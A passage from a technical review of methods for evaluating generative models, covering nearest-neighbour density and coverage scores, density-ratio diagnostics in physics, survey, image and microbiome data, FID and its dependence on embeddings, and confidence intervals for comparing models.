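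Density is less sensitive to outliers than Precision, but a generated sample in a crowded area can lie inside more than k balls and so count for more than 1. In an example by Salvy and colleagues with k = 2, two samples score 3/2 each and a third, which is far from all real data, scores 0. The average is 1, which does not reveal that the third sample is bad. On real images, one weak generator reached a Density of 2.47.

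Collecting more data does not fix this. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) showed in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* that Density is approximately the average of q/p over the real data. That average is 1 for any model that generates samples only within the support of the real data, even if their proportions are wrong. Density therefore approaches 1 for good and bad models alike as the number of samples and k grow. Fox and colleagues add that Density can still be useful for comparing models at the same sample size.

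They also showed that Coverage roughly measures how often q/p is at least 1/k, so most differences in proportion barely affect it. With k = 5, equal numbers of real and generated samples, and a perfect model, each sample we meet while moving outward from a real one is equally likely to be real or generated. The chance of meeting five real samples before any generated one is 1/32, so Coverage is about 0.97. If the model produces half as many samples as it should in that area, the chance rises to (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, and Coverage is still 0.87.

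### Repairing the nearest-neighbour scores

Salvy and colleagues modify Density by capping each generated sample's contribution at 1 and shrinking every ball larger than the median ball to the median size. They then divide the result by the score of the real data, so that the ideal value is 1. In the example with k = 2, the cap on contributions lowers the score from 1 to 2/3, which is correct for two good samples and one bad one.

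For Coverage, they count up to k generated samples in each ball instead of stopping at one. In the calculation above, halving the model's output in an area now lowers the raw score from 0.75 to 0.47. Finally, they rescale the result so that replacing a given share of perfect samples with noise lowers the score by that share.

Other repairs for the same faults include counting a ball only if it contains several samples from the other set, and taking the minimum of two complementary scores. Kim and colleagues proposed a topological version in 2023 that estimates each support from a smoothed density. To remove outliers, they put a confidence band around that density and discard regions where it can't be distinguished from zero. Sykes and colleagues object that its guarantees require distributions without tails. Salvy and colleagues found that it was unstable when they replaced equal shares of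 the real and generated images with noise, which should not have changed the scores.

Räisä and colleagues put the earlier scores through a long series of simple checks, and every score failed many of them. Salvy and colleagues report that the later clipped scores do well on the same checks. The clipped scores were also the only ones to behave correctly in all of the team's own tests. Because the same team designed the scores and chose those tests, independent checks would be more convincing. The team also notes that passing its tests doesn't rule out other failures.

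On CIFAR-10, the best generators had clipped scores of only about 0.4. Salvy and colleagues interpret this as equivalent to a set with 40 percent good images and 60 percent bad ones. A model that gets every image slightly wrong can have the same score, so the score doesn't imply that 60 percent of the images look bad.

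## Finding what a model produces too much or too little of

A score can rank two models, but improving one of them requires knowing which outputs it gets wrong. An evaluator can compute the fitted ratio on held-out real and generated samples, plot a histogram for each set, and look for features shared by the samples with the highest ratios or by those with the lowest. Labels and variables that people understand, such as the digit in an image or the income in a survey record, help with this search.

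### Comparing the two histograms

For the five-category model, the relative density ratio, which runs from 0 to 2, gives these two histograms:

| Relative ratio | Category | Real samples | Generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | 0% | 10% |
| 0.89 | A | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | B | 30% | 30% |
| 1.33 | C | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | D | 10% | 0% |

A kind of data that the model never produces, like category D in the histograms, appears only among real samples, and a kind that it invents, like category E, appears only among generated ones. Favaro, Ore and colleagues (2024), in *CaloDREAM*, a paper on simulating particle detectors, therefore insist on evaluating the ratio on both sets.

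Anything the model generates in the wrong proportion appears in both histograms, but the bars differ in height. If the two sets are the same size, the real bar at any value should be p/q times as high as the generated one, so 0.8 times as high for A and twice as high for C.

The histograms can reveal faults that don't show up in a single score. In *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023) took a set of simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, and made a faulty copy by removing the heaviest ones. They then trained classifiers on 100,000 jets from each set. The AUC was close to 0.5, which would normally suggest that the sets were nearly the same. But the histogram had a long tail of high ratios that contained only heavy jets from the original set.

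The AUC missed this because a difference confined to a small fraction of jets barely changes it. If the removed heavy jets made up 1 percent of the original set, their true density ratio would be infinite, and the ratio of every other jet would be 0.99. A perfect classifier would identify the heavy jets but do no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC would be only 0.505.

However, identifying a fault requires looking at the samples themselves, because similar faults can produce histograms with quite different shapes. When Das and colleagues blurred the masses of the jets in another test, the histogram peaked above 1. They also examined a model of whole collisions that blurred the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle. That histogram peaked below 1, because many generated events lay on either side of the true mass, and it had a second bump near 1.5 for the underproduced events at the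 true mass.

### Faulty showers in a particle detector

A particle that enters a detector called a calorimeter sets off a shower of other particles, which deposit energy in many small cells. Physicists simulate these showers with the program GEANT4. Because GEANT4 is slow, they also train generative models to imitate its output, so the GEANT4 showers serve as the real data.

Das and colleagues trained a classifier on showers from GEANT4 and from a generative model, and converted its predictions into density ratios, which physicists call classifier weights. The detector had three layers. Among the showers started by photons, those with ratios above 1.6 or below 0.6 fell into three groups:

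| Density ratio | What the showers have in common | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 | a few weak deposits in the first two layers, nothing in the third | too few |
| below 0.6 | the same in the first two layers, but a single active cell in the third | too many |
| above 1.6 | very little energy in the first layer, more than usual in the third | too few |

The first two rows probably show the same fault. Training added noise to the data, and a single weak deposit can fall just above or below the detector's minimum energy. The model therefore put a faint deposit in the third layer of many showers that should have had none. Das and colleagues suggest changing the noise or training without it, a much more specific fix than they could have found from a score.

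The third row describes showers that start late. A photon has to turn into an electron and a positron before it starts a shower, so it can pass through the first layer leaving almost no energy there. A positron interacts with the material as soon as it enters, and the underproduced positron showers did have energy in the first layer. This difference fits the physics, so the classifier is less likely to have picked out a meaningless group.

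Showers started by pions were harder to diagnose because the model was wrong almost everywhere. The most noticeable errors were too many showers with no energy in the second and third layers, and too few with many active cells.

Das and colleagues also examined extreme ratios for an improved version of the collision model. Among events with two or three jets and a density ratio below 0.06, at least 95 percent had two jets less than 0.4 apart in angle, closer than the real data allow. High and low ratios also drew their attention to the mass of the third jet, which physicists don't usually check when they evaluate such a model.

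A classifier can also miss a fault that an ordinary plot would show. Favaro and colleagues compared two versions of a newer shower model, one of which generated a compressed representation first. The compressed version often put a little energy in every cell. A histogram of the share of empty cells showed this clearly, but their classifier, which worked on up to 40,500 cells at once, missed it. The classifier did find other problems, apparently involving several layers at once, that were hard to see in simple plots. The plots a specialist would normally make are therefore still useful when the ratio is near 1.

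### Missing zeros in survey data

For a table with named columns, one can plot each record's estimated ratio against one variable at a time to look for patterns. Volker and colleagues did this with their synthetic versions of the U.S. Current Population Survey. The fit used eight variables, including household income, property taxes and social security payments.

The simpler of the two synthesis methods did not account for the many people who receive no social security. It predicted the cube root of each payment by linear regression and added random variation. This almost never produces a payment of exactly zero, and it produced many negative ones. The plotted ratio had a bump at zero, where there were too few synthetic records, and fell below 0.01 just above zero, where there were far too many. It had a larger bump near $12,000, where there were also too few.

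The second method predicted whether a payment was zero, and predicted the amount only if it was not. It did the same for property taxes. The clear pattern disappeared from the plots, which fits the fall in the mean Pearson divergence from 0.405 to 0.104. Even the worst data set after the repair had a divergence of 0.128, well below the 0.318 of the best one before it.

This was more a demonstration than a discovery, because both methods were part of the study's design and an ordinary histogram of the payments also shows that the zeros are missing. The ratio should be more useful when nobody knows which of many variables to plot, or when the fault lies in a combination of variables. A plot of the ratio against a single variable may then show no clear pattern, because the other variables also affect the ratio.

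Faults among unusual records may also stay hidden, because uLSIF pulls its estimates toward zero where data are scarce. Volker and colleagues see a privacy advantage in this. If the ratio rose sharply around one isolated real record, publishing the ratio could reveal where that record lies.

### Sorting images by label

Images have no columns to plot against, but they often come with labels. If the real samples have labels, the ratio can show which groups the model neglects, even when nobody has labelled the generated samples. For the samples in a group,

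average of q(x)/p(x) over the group's real samples = (group's share of generated data) / (group's share of real data).

Let p be the density of real data and q the density of generated data. The average of q/p over the real samples in a category equals the category's share of generated data divided by its share of real data, because p cancels in the average. If the average for category C is 0.5, the model produces half as many samples from C as it should. The average leaves out generated samples that lie where no real data occur. If the estimator gives the relative ratio r = 2p/(p + q), then q/p = (2 − r)/r.

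Averaging r itself can be misleading because the true relative ratio, averaged over all the real samples, is more than 1 whenever the two distributions differ. For the five-category model, this average is 1.12. A group of real images can therefore average above 1 without being underproduced as a whole, so it is safer to compare groups with each other than with 1.

Xu and colleagues used digit labels to examine a GAN and a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and generates new images by decoding random codes. They fitted the ratio to the 60,000 training images and evaluated it on 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated ones. The squared Hellinger distance to the mixture was 0.277 for the autoencoder and 0.135 for the GAN, out of a maximum of 0.293. Both distances came from the training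 loss, so overfitting may have raised them.

The autoencoder's two histograms hardly overlapped, so almost every real image looked underproduced and almost every generated one overproduced. The GAN's histograms both ranged from 0 to 2, so the digit labels were more informative. The digits 1 and 6 had the largest share of real images with ratios above 1, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the GAN under-represents them. The most overproduced images were round, spread-out digits such as 5 and 8. The results for 1, 5 and 8 stayed the same when the researchers changed the function that keeps the network's output between 0 and 2.

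These results could mean that the GAN draws too few sixes, or that it draws enough of them but in too few styles. The average of (2 − r)/r for each digit would help distinguish them. A more direct check is to run a digit classifier on the generated images and count the sixes.

*Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, by Ravuri, Rey and colleagues, uses a related method that also gives every sample a value. The method changes the weights of the real images as little as possible while making their weighted average embedding equal the average embedding of the generated images. Real images unlike anything the model produces get weights near zero. Each weight, multiplied by the number of real images, plays the same role as q/p.

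An experiment to test the method used the CIFAR-10 training set as the output of a pretend model, with up to eight of its ten classes removed. It added up the weights of the test images in each class and compared the totals with the true class shares. With eight classes missing, the Hellinger distance from the true shares was 0.27 for the best version of the method, 0.48 for Coverage and 0.61 for Recall. The method was therefore the most accurate of the three, but still well short of exact.

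Ravuri and colleagues also looked within a single class, monarch butterflies, for real images with a weight of zero. Both image generators they examined had trouble with swarms of butterflies, and one also had trouble with butterflies that filled much of the picture. The data set has no labels for these features, so someone had to look at the images to notice them.

### Regressing the ratio on the attributes of faces

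CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. With so many overlapping attributes, regression is more practical than sorting the images into groups. Xu and colleagues generated 160,000 faces with a pretrained diffusion model and trained a network to estimate the relative ratio between these and the 162,770 real training images. All the images were 64 by 64 pixels.

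The generated faces looked realistic, but 159,719 of the 160,000 had a ratio below 0.1026, the lowest value for any real image. Xu and colleagues describe the generated faces with ratios near zero as centred portraits with plain backgrounds, even lighting, and neutral to positive expressions. They suspect that the model produces a kind of average face.

They then used the 40 attributes to predict log(2 − r) for the real images. Since 2 − r equals 2/(1 + p/q), this quantity falls as the density ratio rises. A negative coefficient therefore means that the model underproduces faces with that attribute more than other faces. "5 o'Clock Shadow" had the most negative coefficient and "Wearing Hat" had the most positive. Both attributes kept these positions when the network had a different output function.

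The first attribute, "five o'clock shadow", normally means stubble. Xu and colleagues take it to mean strong lighting that casts shadows below the face, and conclude that the model has difficulty with shadows. If the label has its usual meaning here, the regression points to unshaven men rather than lighting.

### Why the face results are hard to interpret

Overfitting is one reason to doubt that these ratios measure missing or invented kinds of face. Xu and colleagues evaluated the ratio on the same real and generated images they had used to fit it, which may have pushed the two histograms apart. A fairer test could have used CelebA's 19,962 test images and new faces from the diffusion model.

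The second is that the separation may come from tiny errors or faint artefacts unrelated to the kind of face. A 64-by-64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and a model can easily get fine texture slightly wrong. The real images may also contain traces of compression or resizing that the generated ones lack.

The low ratios of these portraits don't show that the portraits are too uniform. Since 99.8 percent of the generated images had lower ratios than every real image, the portraits are typical of what the model produces. Showing that they are too uniform would require comparing how often real and generated faces are frontal, smiling or evenly lit.

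The regression has a similar weakness. With so little overlap, the estimated density ratio at a real image could almost as easily be 100 as 10,000, and log(2 − r) differs greatly between the two. The coefficients may reflect how easily the network recognises a photograph as real. A hat, for example, might hide an artefact that is easier to detect in hair.

The numbers reported by Xu and colleagues do not support their further conclusion that the diffusion model has good support coverage. They base it on the ratios of real and generated images having a similar range, from near 0 to near 2. But the range of ratios that contains every real image contains only 281 generated ones, or 0.18 percent. If the estimate is accurate, the model produces images in that range about 570 times too rarely, and precision and recall at λ = 1 are both below 0.002.

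The average ratio leads to the same conclusion. The relative ratio must average 1 over an equal mix of real and generated images, so its averages over the two sets must add up to 2. From the reported counts, the average over the generated images can be at most about 0.11, so the average over the real images must be at least about 1.89. Xu and colleagues treat values near 2 as a sign of poor coverage. If the average over the real images was lower than 1.89, the estimate was not a valid density ratio.

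The model could still have complete support coverage, since any probability above zero counts. But 281 images are too few to show this, and a few high ratios among them can't establish that every kind of face is present. The results also don't show that the model misses nearly all real faces, because memorisation and artefacts could explain the separation.

Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. One is to apply the same slight blur and compression to both sets, refit the ratio, and evaluate it on new images. If most of the separation disappears, it came from fine detail. Another is to train a classifier to recognise each attribute and count how often it occurs in both sets. If 5 percent of real faces wore hats and only 1 percent of generated ones did, the model would be producing too few hats, regardless of any pixel-level differences. Xu and colleagues tried comparing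 embeddings instead of pixels, but found that this smoothed out the differences and that the results depended heavily on the choice of embedding.

### Correlating the ratio with gut bacteria

The American Gut Project collects samples of people's gut bacteria. People can't judge such data by eye, so a measure that locates errors is especially useful. Xu and colleagues had 10,443 training samples and 2,611 test samples, each described by the proportions of 614 kinds of bacteria, or taxa. The generator was a flow-matching model, which learns to move random noise gradually toward the data.

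The standard plots of diversity within and between samples suggested that the generator worked well, but the density ratio suggested otherwise. Real and generated samples again had similar ranges of ratios, but most generated samples lay where there were hardly any real ones. This evidence is better than the evidence for the faces, because the network was evaluated on test samples and newly generated ones. However, the test samples were not fully independent, since they were also used to decide when to stop training.

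To find out which bacteria were responsible, Xu and colleagues pooled the real and generated samples and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the ratio and the abundance of each class of bacteria. A positive value means the class is more abundant in samples that look real, so the model produces too little of it. The correlation was 0.48 for Clostridia, 0.42 for Coriobacteriia and 0.40 for Bacteroidia, but −0.39 for Opitutae and −0.36 for Elusimicrobia. In general, the model seemed to produce too little of large classes such as Clostridia and too much of classes with few members.

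These correlations depend on one another because, before calculating them, Xu and colleagues took the logarithm of each abundance and subtracted the sample's average logarithm. A surplus of one class therefore lowers the values of all the others. With ten classes, a tenfold increase in one lowers the other nine by 0.23 each. If the model produced too much of several rare classes, Clostridia could seem too scarce even if its share was right.

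The cause may be the same as in the survey data. Most samples contain only some of the 614 taxa, so the real table has many exact zeros. The generator worked with transformed proportions, and reversing that transformation gives small positive numbers but never exactly zero. Unless the output was rounded, a classifier could recognise generated samples by their tiny nonzero amounts of rare bacteria. This would explain both the strong separation and the apparent surplus of rare classes. Counting the zeros in each column of both tables would be a quick check.

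### Reweighting and filtering the samples

Researchers can sometimes use the density ratio to correct a fault as well as find it. The simplest way is to weight each generated sample by its ratio in any later analysis. Das and colleagues did this for their collision model, which produced too few pairs of jets with an angular distance between 0.4 and 1.5. After weighting, the distribution of these distances closely matched the real one.

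People who need unweighted samples can filter the generated ones instead. The standard filter keeps each sample with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio. In the five-category example, the largest ratio among generated samples is 2, so the filter keeps 40 percent of A, half of B, all of C and none of E. Of 1,000 generated samples, about 450 remain: 200 from A, 150 from B and 100 from C. These three categories are now in the right proportions relative to one another, but D is still missing. Filtering also discards most samples when some ratios are large. If the largest is 100, only about one sample in 100 remains.

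A cruder filter removes every sample with a ratio below some threshold. This can remove invented data, but it doesn't help with kinds of data that the model produces too rarely. Sometimes the diagnosis makes a classifier unnecessary. For example, if real jets are never less than 0.4 apart, a simple rule can reject generated events whose jets are closer than that.

Reweighting and filtering rely on the ratio more heavily than diagnosis does, because they use it to weight or remove samples that no one has looked at. Removing every generated face with a lower ratio than any real face would leave 281 out of 160,000. If artefacts caused the low ratios, the remaining faces would be those with the faintest artefacts, and they might not be a more representative group of people.

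Weights can also leak private information because they depend on the real data. Volker and colleagues point out that releasing weights with synthetic data requires a differentially private estimate of the ratio, which no single person's record can change by much. Repairing the generator avoids releasing weights and is the only one of these remedies that can supply kinds of data the model never produced.

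## Telling apart models that look alike in low-dimensional plots

People often compare generators by plotting real and generated samples on the same two axes and checking which generator's points best overlap the real ones. Two models can look equally good in such a plot even if one is much worse, because distributions that differ greatly in many dimensions can look almost the same in two.

### Why a projection can hide a difference but not create one

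A projection T maps each sample x to a point T(x) in fewer dimensions. If the real and generated data have the same distribution, so do their projections. If they differ, the density ratio at a point t of the plot is an average of the original ratios:

p_T(t)/q_T(t) = average of p(x)/q(x) over the generated data with T(x) = t.

(This formula assumes that the model can produce everything that occurs in the real data, but the conclusion below holds without it.)

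Suppose that half of the generated samples at some point of the plot have a ratio of 1.6 and the other half a ratio of 0.4. The ratio in the plot is then their average, 1, so neither error is visible. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function f of the ratio, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). Projecting the distributions therefore can't increase the f-divergence between them, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

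Mapping each sample to its density ratio loses nothing, as the theorem by Xu and colleagues shows, but most projections do lose something.

The inequality is about distributions, so a plot of finite samples can still mislead if its axes were chosen using the knowledge of which samples are real. With 600 samples and 1,000 continuous variables, some linear projection separates the real samples from the generated ones perfectly, even if the model is perfect. Anyone who searches for the axes that best separate the two groups should therefore check them on new samples.

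### Three bits with even parity

In the earlier survey with three yes-or-no questions, a plot can completely hide the difference between the real and generated data. Every real record has an even number of yeses, while the model picks each answer independently, with equal chances of yes and no.

| Outcomes | Real (P), each | Model (Q), each | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
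| 001, 010, 100, 111 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Half of the model's output is impossible under the real distribution, but no plot of one or two bits can show this. For example, the first two bits are both 0 with probability 0.25 under both the real distribution and the model. In the real data, they always come from 000, while the model produces 000 and 001 with probability 0.125 each. More samples would only make the two plots more alike.

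On all three bits together, the total variation is 0.5, and the best possible classifier is right 75 percent of the time. A logistic regression on the three bits would do no better than chance, because the means and correlations match. A decision tree can find the pattern, but its first two splits bring no improvement, and only the third separates possible from impossible records. The tree still finds the pattern when there are only three variables, but 123 variables form 302,621 possible triples, and a tree that chooses one split at a time would probably never find the right one. An estimate of the density ratio may therefore miss a difference that is present in the true ratio.

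Some one-dimensional summaries do show the fault. For example, the number of ones is 0 or 2 in every real record, but 1 or 3 in half of the model's records. Two different distributions always differ in at least one projection onto a line (the Cramér–Wold theorem), but it is hard to know which one to plot.

### Four generators of gut-microbiome data

Awaya and colleagues compared four generators whose plots were hard to tell apart. They pooled gut-bacteria samples from several published studies, including studies of inflammatory bowel disease and prediabetes. After dropping rare taxa, they had the proportions of 123 taxa in each sample. They used 1,641 samples for training and 411 for testing.

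The simplest generator was a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for proportions. Sampling from it is equivalent to drawing each taxon's amount independently and dividing by the total, so it can't reproduce groups of bacteria that tend to flourish together. The Dirichlet tree model divides the total among the branches of a tree, then divides each branch's share among smaller branches, so it can reproduce some of these groups. The other two generators were neural networks, a flow-matching model and MB-GAN (a GAN designed for microbiome data).

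The plots used the Bray-Curtis distance, which for proportions is half the sum of the absolute differences between two samples. Principal coordinates analysis, a standard method, then placed the samples in a plane so that the distances between points matched the Bray-Curtis distances as closely as possible. In the plot against the test data, the Dirichlet model's samples seemed to cover a smaller area than the real ones, but the other three models were hard to tell apart. The plot against the training data was more informative, and Awaya and colleagues describe MB-GAN's samples in it as overlapping most with the real ones.

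They then used the Bayesian trees to estimate a density ratio for each generator, with 95 percent credible intervals. MB-GAN's log ratios were the closest to zero across the data. Its intervals included zero for 50.4 percent of the real test samples (207 of 411) and 38.1 percent of the synthetic ones, the largest shares of the four generators. So the ratio distinguished models that looked alike in the test-data plot, and showed that the best of them was still clearly wrong in many places.

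This ranking applies to these particular fits. Awaya and colleagues were not trying to show which generator is best, which they say would require tuning each one more carefully.

### What an interval that includes zero can mean

An interval for the log ratio includes zero if the model fits well at that point, or if there are too few data to tell. To see how easily the second can happen, suppose the model also generated 411 samples and we count the samples in a region chosen in advance. If the region holds 10 percent of both sets, the variance formula for categories gives an interval for the density ratio of 0.66 to 1.51. If it holds 2 percent of both, the interval is 0.38 to 2.60. If the model produced half as many samples as it should in a region with 2 percent of the real data, we would miss the shortfall in roughly four out of five data sets.

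The Bayesian trees add to this ambiguity because they pull their estimates toward a ratio of 1, and more strongly when the sample is small. Awaya and colleagues found that MB-GAN looked especially good on the test data, but that may be partly because the test set was only a quarter the size of the training set.

A better way to show a good fit is to decide beforehand which ratios are close enough to 1, such as 0.8 to 1.25. An interval entirely inside this range is evidence of a good fit, one entirely outside is evidence of a bad fit, and one that overlaps the edge leaves the question undecided. For a region that holds 10 percent of both sets, the interval fits inside the range only if there are about 1,400 real and 1,400 generated samples in total. For a region that holds 2 percent, it takes about 7,600 of each. By this standard, 411 test samples can't show that MB-GAN fits well except in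 very large regions.

Comparing the generators with one another is safer. All four were evaluated on the same test samples, so a shortage of real data affected them all. MB-GAN's larger share of intervals that included zero is some evidence that it came closest to the real data.

### Raw data or an embedding

With 123 taxa, one can fit the ratio to the data themselves. For images, evaluators usually compute an embedding first. If z is the embedding of x, the density ratio splits into two factors:

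p(x)/q(x) = p(z)/q(z) × p(x|z)/q(x|z).

The factor p(z)/q(z) compares the embeddings, and p(x|z)/q(x|z) compares what the embedding discards. A ratio fitted to embeddings estimates only p(z)/q(z). If we embed the three bits by keeping the first two, p(z)/q(z) is 1 everywhere, and the entire error is in p(x|z)/q(x|z).

Raw data keep every difference between real and generated samples, including trivial ones such as the compression artifacts that may have separated the real celebrity faces from the generated ones. An embedding can remove these artifacts and make the two sets overlap, which makes the density ratio much easier to estimate.

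An embedding determines in advance which differences between real and generated data the density ratio can detect. A network trained to recognise objects, for example, may not encode whether a hand has six fingers, because that rarely helps with recognition. For scientific tables with a moderate number of columns, the raw data are usually the better choice, because the analyst seldom knows which differences will matter later. For photographs, there is often no practical alternative to an embedding, so it makes sense to try several.

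### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most widely used score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), depends on both an embedding and a strong simplification. To compute it, one passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 numbers for each image. One then calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g), and combines them:

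FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. This is the squared distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances, in the sense of how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. With a single number per image, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². If the means are 0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations 1 and 1.2, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

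The Fréchet distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ in other ways. It would be zero for the three-bit example and for the earlier comparison of log-normal data with the normal distribution fitted to them. *The Fault in Our Metrics* gives a similar example with two sets of five points, each forming a pentagon.

FID also depends heavily on sample size. The same paper compared random sets of real ImageNet training photographs with the full training set of about 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. All three sets came from the right distribution, so the differences are due to sample size alone. FIDs are therefore comparable only between sets of equal size. A generator that had memorized those 50,000 photographs would also score 0.85. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang,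 Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real validation photographs, which are not in the training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, although people can still easily tell their pictures from photographs.

A worse FID doesn't always mean worse pictures. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. With 50 sampling steps, the FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24 percent of it. That direction ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the generated images lay too far toward the simple end.

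Increasing the number of steps from 15 to 50 improved the pictures according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, but it also raised the FID, which is worse. About two thirds of that increase came from the same direction, because the images became even simpler. The model had therefore moved further from the real distribution, although each picture may also have been better. It would be a mistake to use the FID to measure the quality of individual pictures, or ImageReward to measure distance from the real distribution.

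### How the choice of embedding changes rankings

Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabeled images, can completely change a ranking. The table shows Fréchet distances for seven of the 32 ImageNet generators and settings in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, ordered by their Inception score. Values are not comparable between the two columns.

| Generator | Inception (FID) | DINOv2 |
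|---|---|---|
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88 |
| RAR-XL | 1.19 | 263 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 80 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 |

RAR-XL falls from second place to sixth, and JiT-H/16 rises from fifth to first. These changes are far larger than the variation between repeated runs. We can't tell from the table which column is right, because both embeddings are biased.

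Rankings are more stable when the embeddings are closely related. *GPIC* (2026) computed the distance with eight variants of DINOv2, which differed in size and one design detail. Across five generators, the agreement between the eight rankings was 0.795 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). But these variants were all trained in much the same way, so they probably fail to capture many of the same things.

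*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reports a smaller disagreement in its comparison of image-editing models. OpenAI's model came closest to real images in an embedding from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, while Qwen's came closest in one from DINOv3. The other two models ranked the same in both. However, a jury of vision-language models accepted OpenAI's images only third most often.

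Training an embedding on data from the domain being evaluated does not necessarily make it better. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) cites a comparison for medical images in which a network trained on radiology scans agreed less with human judgements of realism than one trained on ordinary photographs.

The choice matters most when a generator has been tuned to the embedding used to judge it. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze a generator and searched for a fixed noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every image. The noise was clearly visible, yet the FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. They also trained a generator to reduce the Fréchet distance directly. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, its Inception score improved by 29.4 percent while its CLIP score got 8.5 percent worse.

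Indirect tuning can have the same effect. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) notes that a CLIP-based score is the more independent check for a generator built on DINOv2 features. Yang and colleagues use six embeddings. In each, they divide the Fréchet distance of generated images by that of real validation images, then average the six ratios. Validation images score 1 by definition, and the best generator they trained scored 1.89, a clear gap that FID alone would not show.

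Averaging over embeddings doesn't recover the information that means and covariances leave out. Fitting a density ratio in each embedding avoids this loss. Samples with extreme ratios in several embeddings are worth inspecting.

### Comparing two models on the same real data

To choose between two models, one needs only the difference between their errors, which can be much easier to estimate than either error. Gao, Sun and Su (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, use this to get a confidence interval. For models with densities q₁ and q₂, their relative score is

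KL(P‖Q₂) − KL(P‖Q₁) = E_P[log p − log q₂] − E_P[log p − log q₁] = E_P[log q₁ − log q₂].

A positive score means that model 1 is closer to the real distribution. The term E_P[log p], the negative entropy of the real data, is unknown and very hard to estimate in many dimensions, but it cancels, leaving the average of log q₁(x) − log q₂(x) over real data. If both models provide their densities, one can compute this difference for each of n held-out real samples. The mean of the differences estimates the score, and their standard deviation divided by √n gives the standard error of that estimate.

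In the three-bit example, suppose model 1 produces an even number of ones 90 percent of the time and model 2 draws independent bits. Every possible real record has probability 0.225 under model 1 and 0.125 under model 2, so each one adds log(0.225/0.125), or 0.59, to the score. The score therefore favors model 1 from the first record, although all plots of two bits are the same for both models.

*A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison* (2015) had already shown that real samples are enough to estimate differences in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Gao, Sun and Su prove that, among f-divergences with a smooth f, only multiples of KL divergence allow the cancellation that makes this possible. For example, the difference in squared Hellinger distance is Σ√p(√q₁ − √q₂), which still contains the unknown p under a square root.

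In simulations with 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, the intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should. Estimating the two divergences separately and subtracting them did not give reliable intervals. Kernel methods gave reliable intervals but detected differences less often. For samples of about 100 or fewer, Gao, Sun and Su adjust the interval for skewness and heavy tails.

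### What the relative score found

One comparison on CIFAR-10 tested the same diffusion model with 50 and with 100 sampling steps. The FIDs were similar (4.67 and 4.16), and an interval for the difference in a kernel-based score included zero. The relative score was −17.02, with a 90 percent interval of −17.40 to −16.63, so the 100-step version was clearly closer to the real data. The difference is only about 0.008 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, so it may not be visible.

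In the same experiment, the density-ratio score and FID disagree, which the paper doesn't discuss. A normalizing flow, which generates images by an invertible transformation, had a much better FID than a variational autoencoder (83 against 176). But its score relative to the best diffusion model was much worse, between −148,000 and −118,000, compared with about −8,500 for the autoencoder. A few real images with extremely low probability under a model can dominate this score, so it can rank models very differently from a score based on typical images.

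Gao, Sun and Su compared versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on lines from Wikipedia. The full model and a copy with less precise arithmetic differed by between −0.002 and 0.008 per line. This interval includes zero and, unlike the wide intervals in the microbiome study, is very narrow, so it is good evidence that the two versions are nearly equivalent. The next smaller model differed from the full one by at least 12. The signs in this comparison are the reverse of the paper's definition, but perplexity, a standard measure of fit, confirms that the larger models are better.

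### When a model has no usable density

The relative score requires each model's density at every real test sample. As Diefenbacher and colleagues explain, normalizing flows give this density directly, and autoregressive models, which produce one element at a time, give it by multiplying probabilities. Diffusion and flow-matching models require a numerical integration for each sample. GANs and variational autoencoders do not give an exact density, so the score cannot be used for MB-GAN, and the autoencoder's result above is somewhat doubtful.

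The score is also infinite if one model gives zero probability to a single real test sample. And it only ranks the models. *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison* notes that there is no standard for how low a Kullback-Leibler divergence must be to show that a model is good enough, so the higher-ranked model may still be poor.

An evaluator can compare models that lack densities using scores based on the density ratio, with the same real samples for every model. The evaluator fits each model's ratio on one part of the real data and computes the model's squared Hellinger distance on the rest, then resamples the held-out real data several hundred times and records the difference between the models' distances on each resampled set. An unusual batch of real samples tends to affect both distances alike, so much of the noise cancels. If each distance has a standard error of 0.02 and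 their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, compared with 0.028 for separate test sets.

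## What finite samples cannot settle

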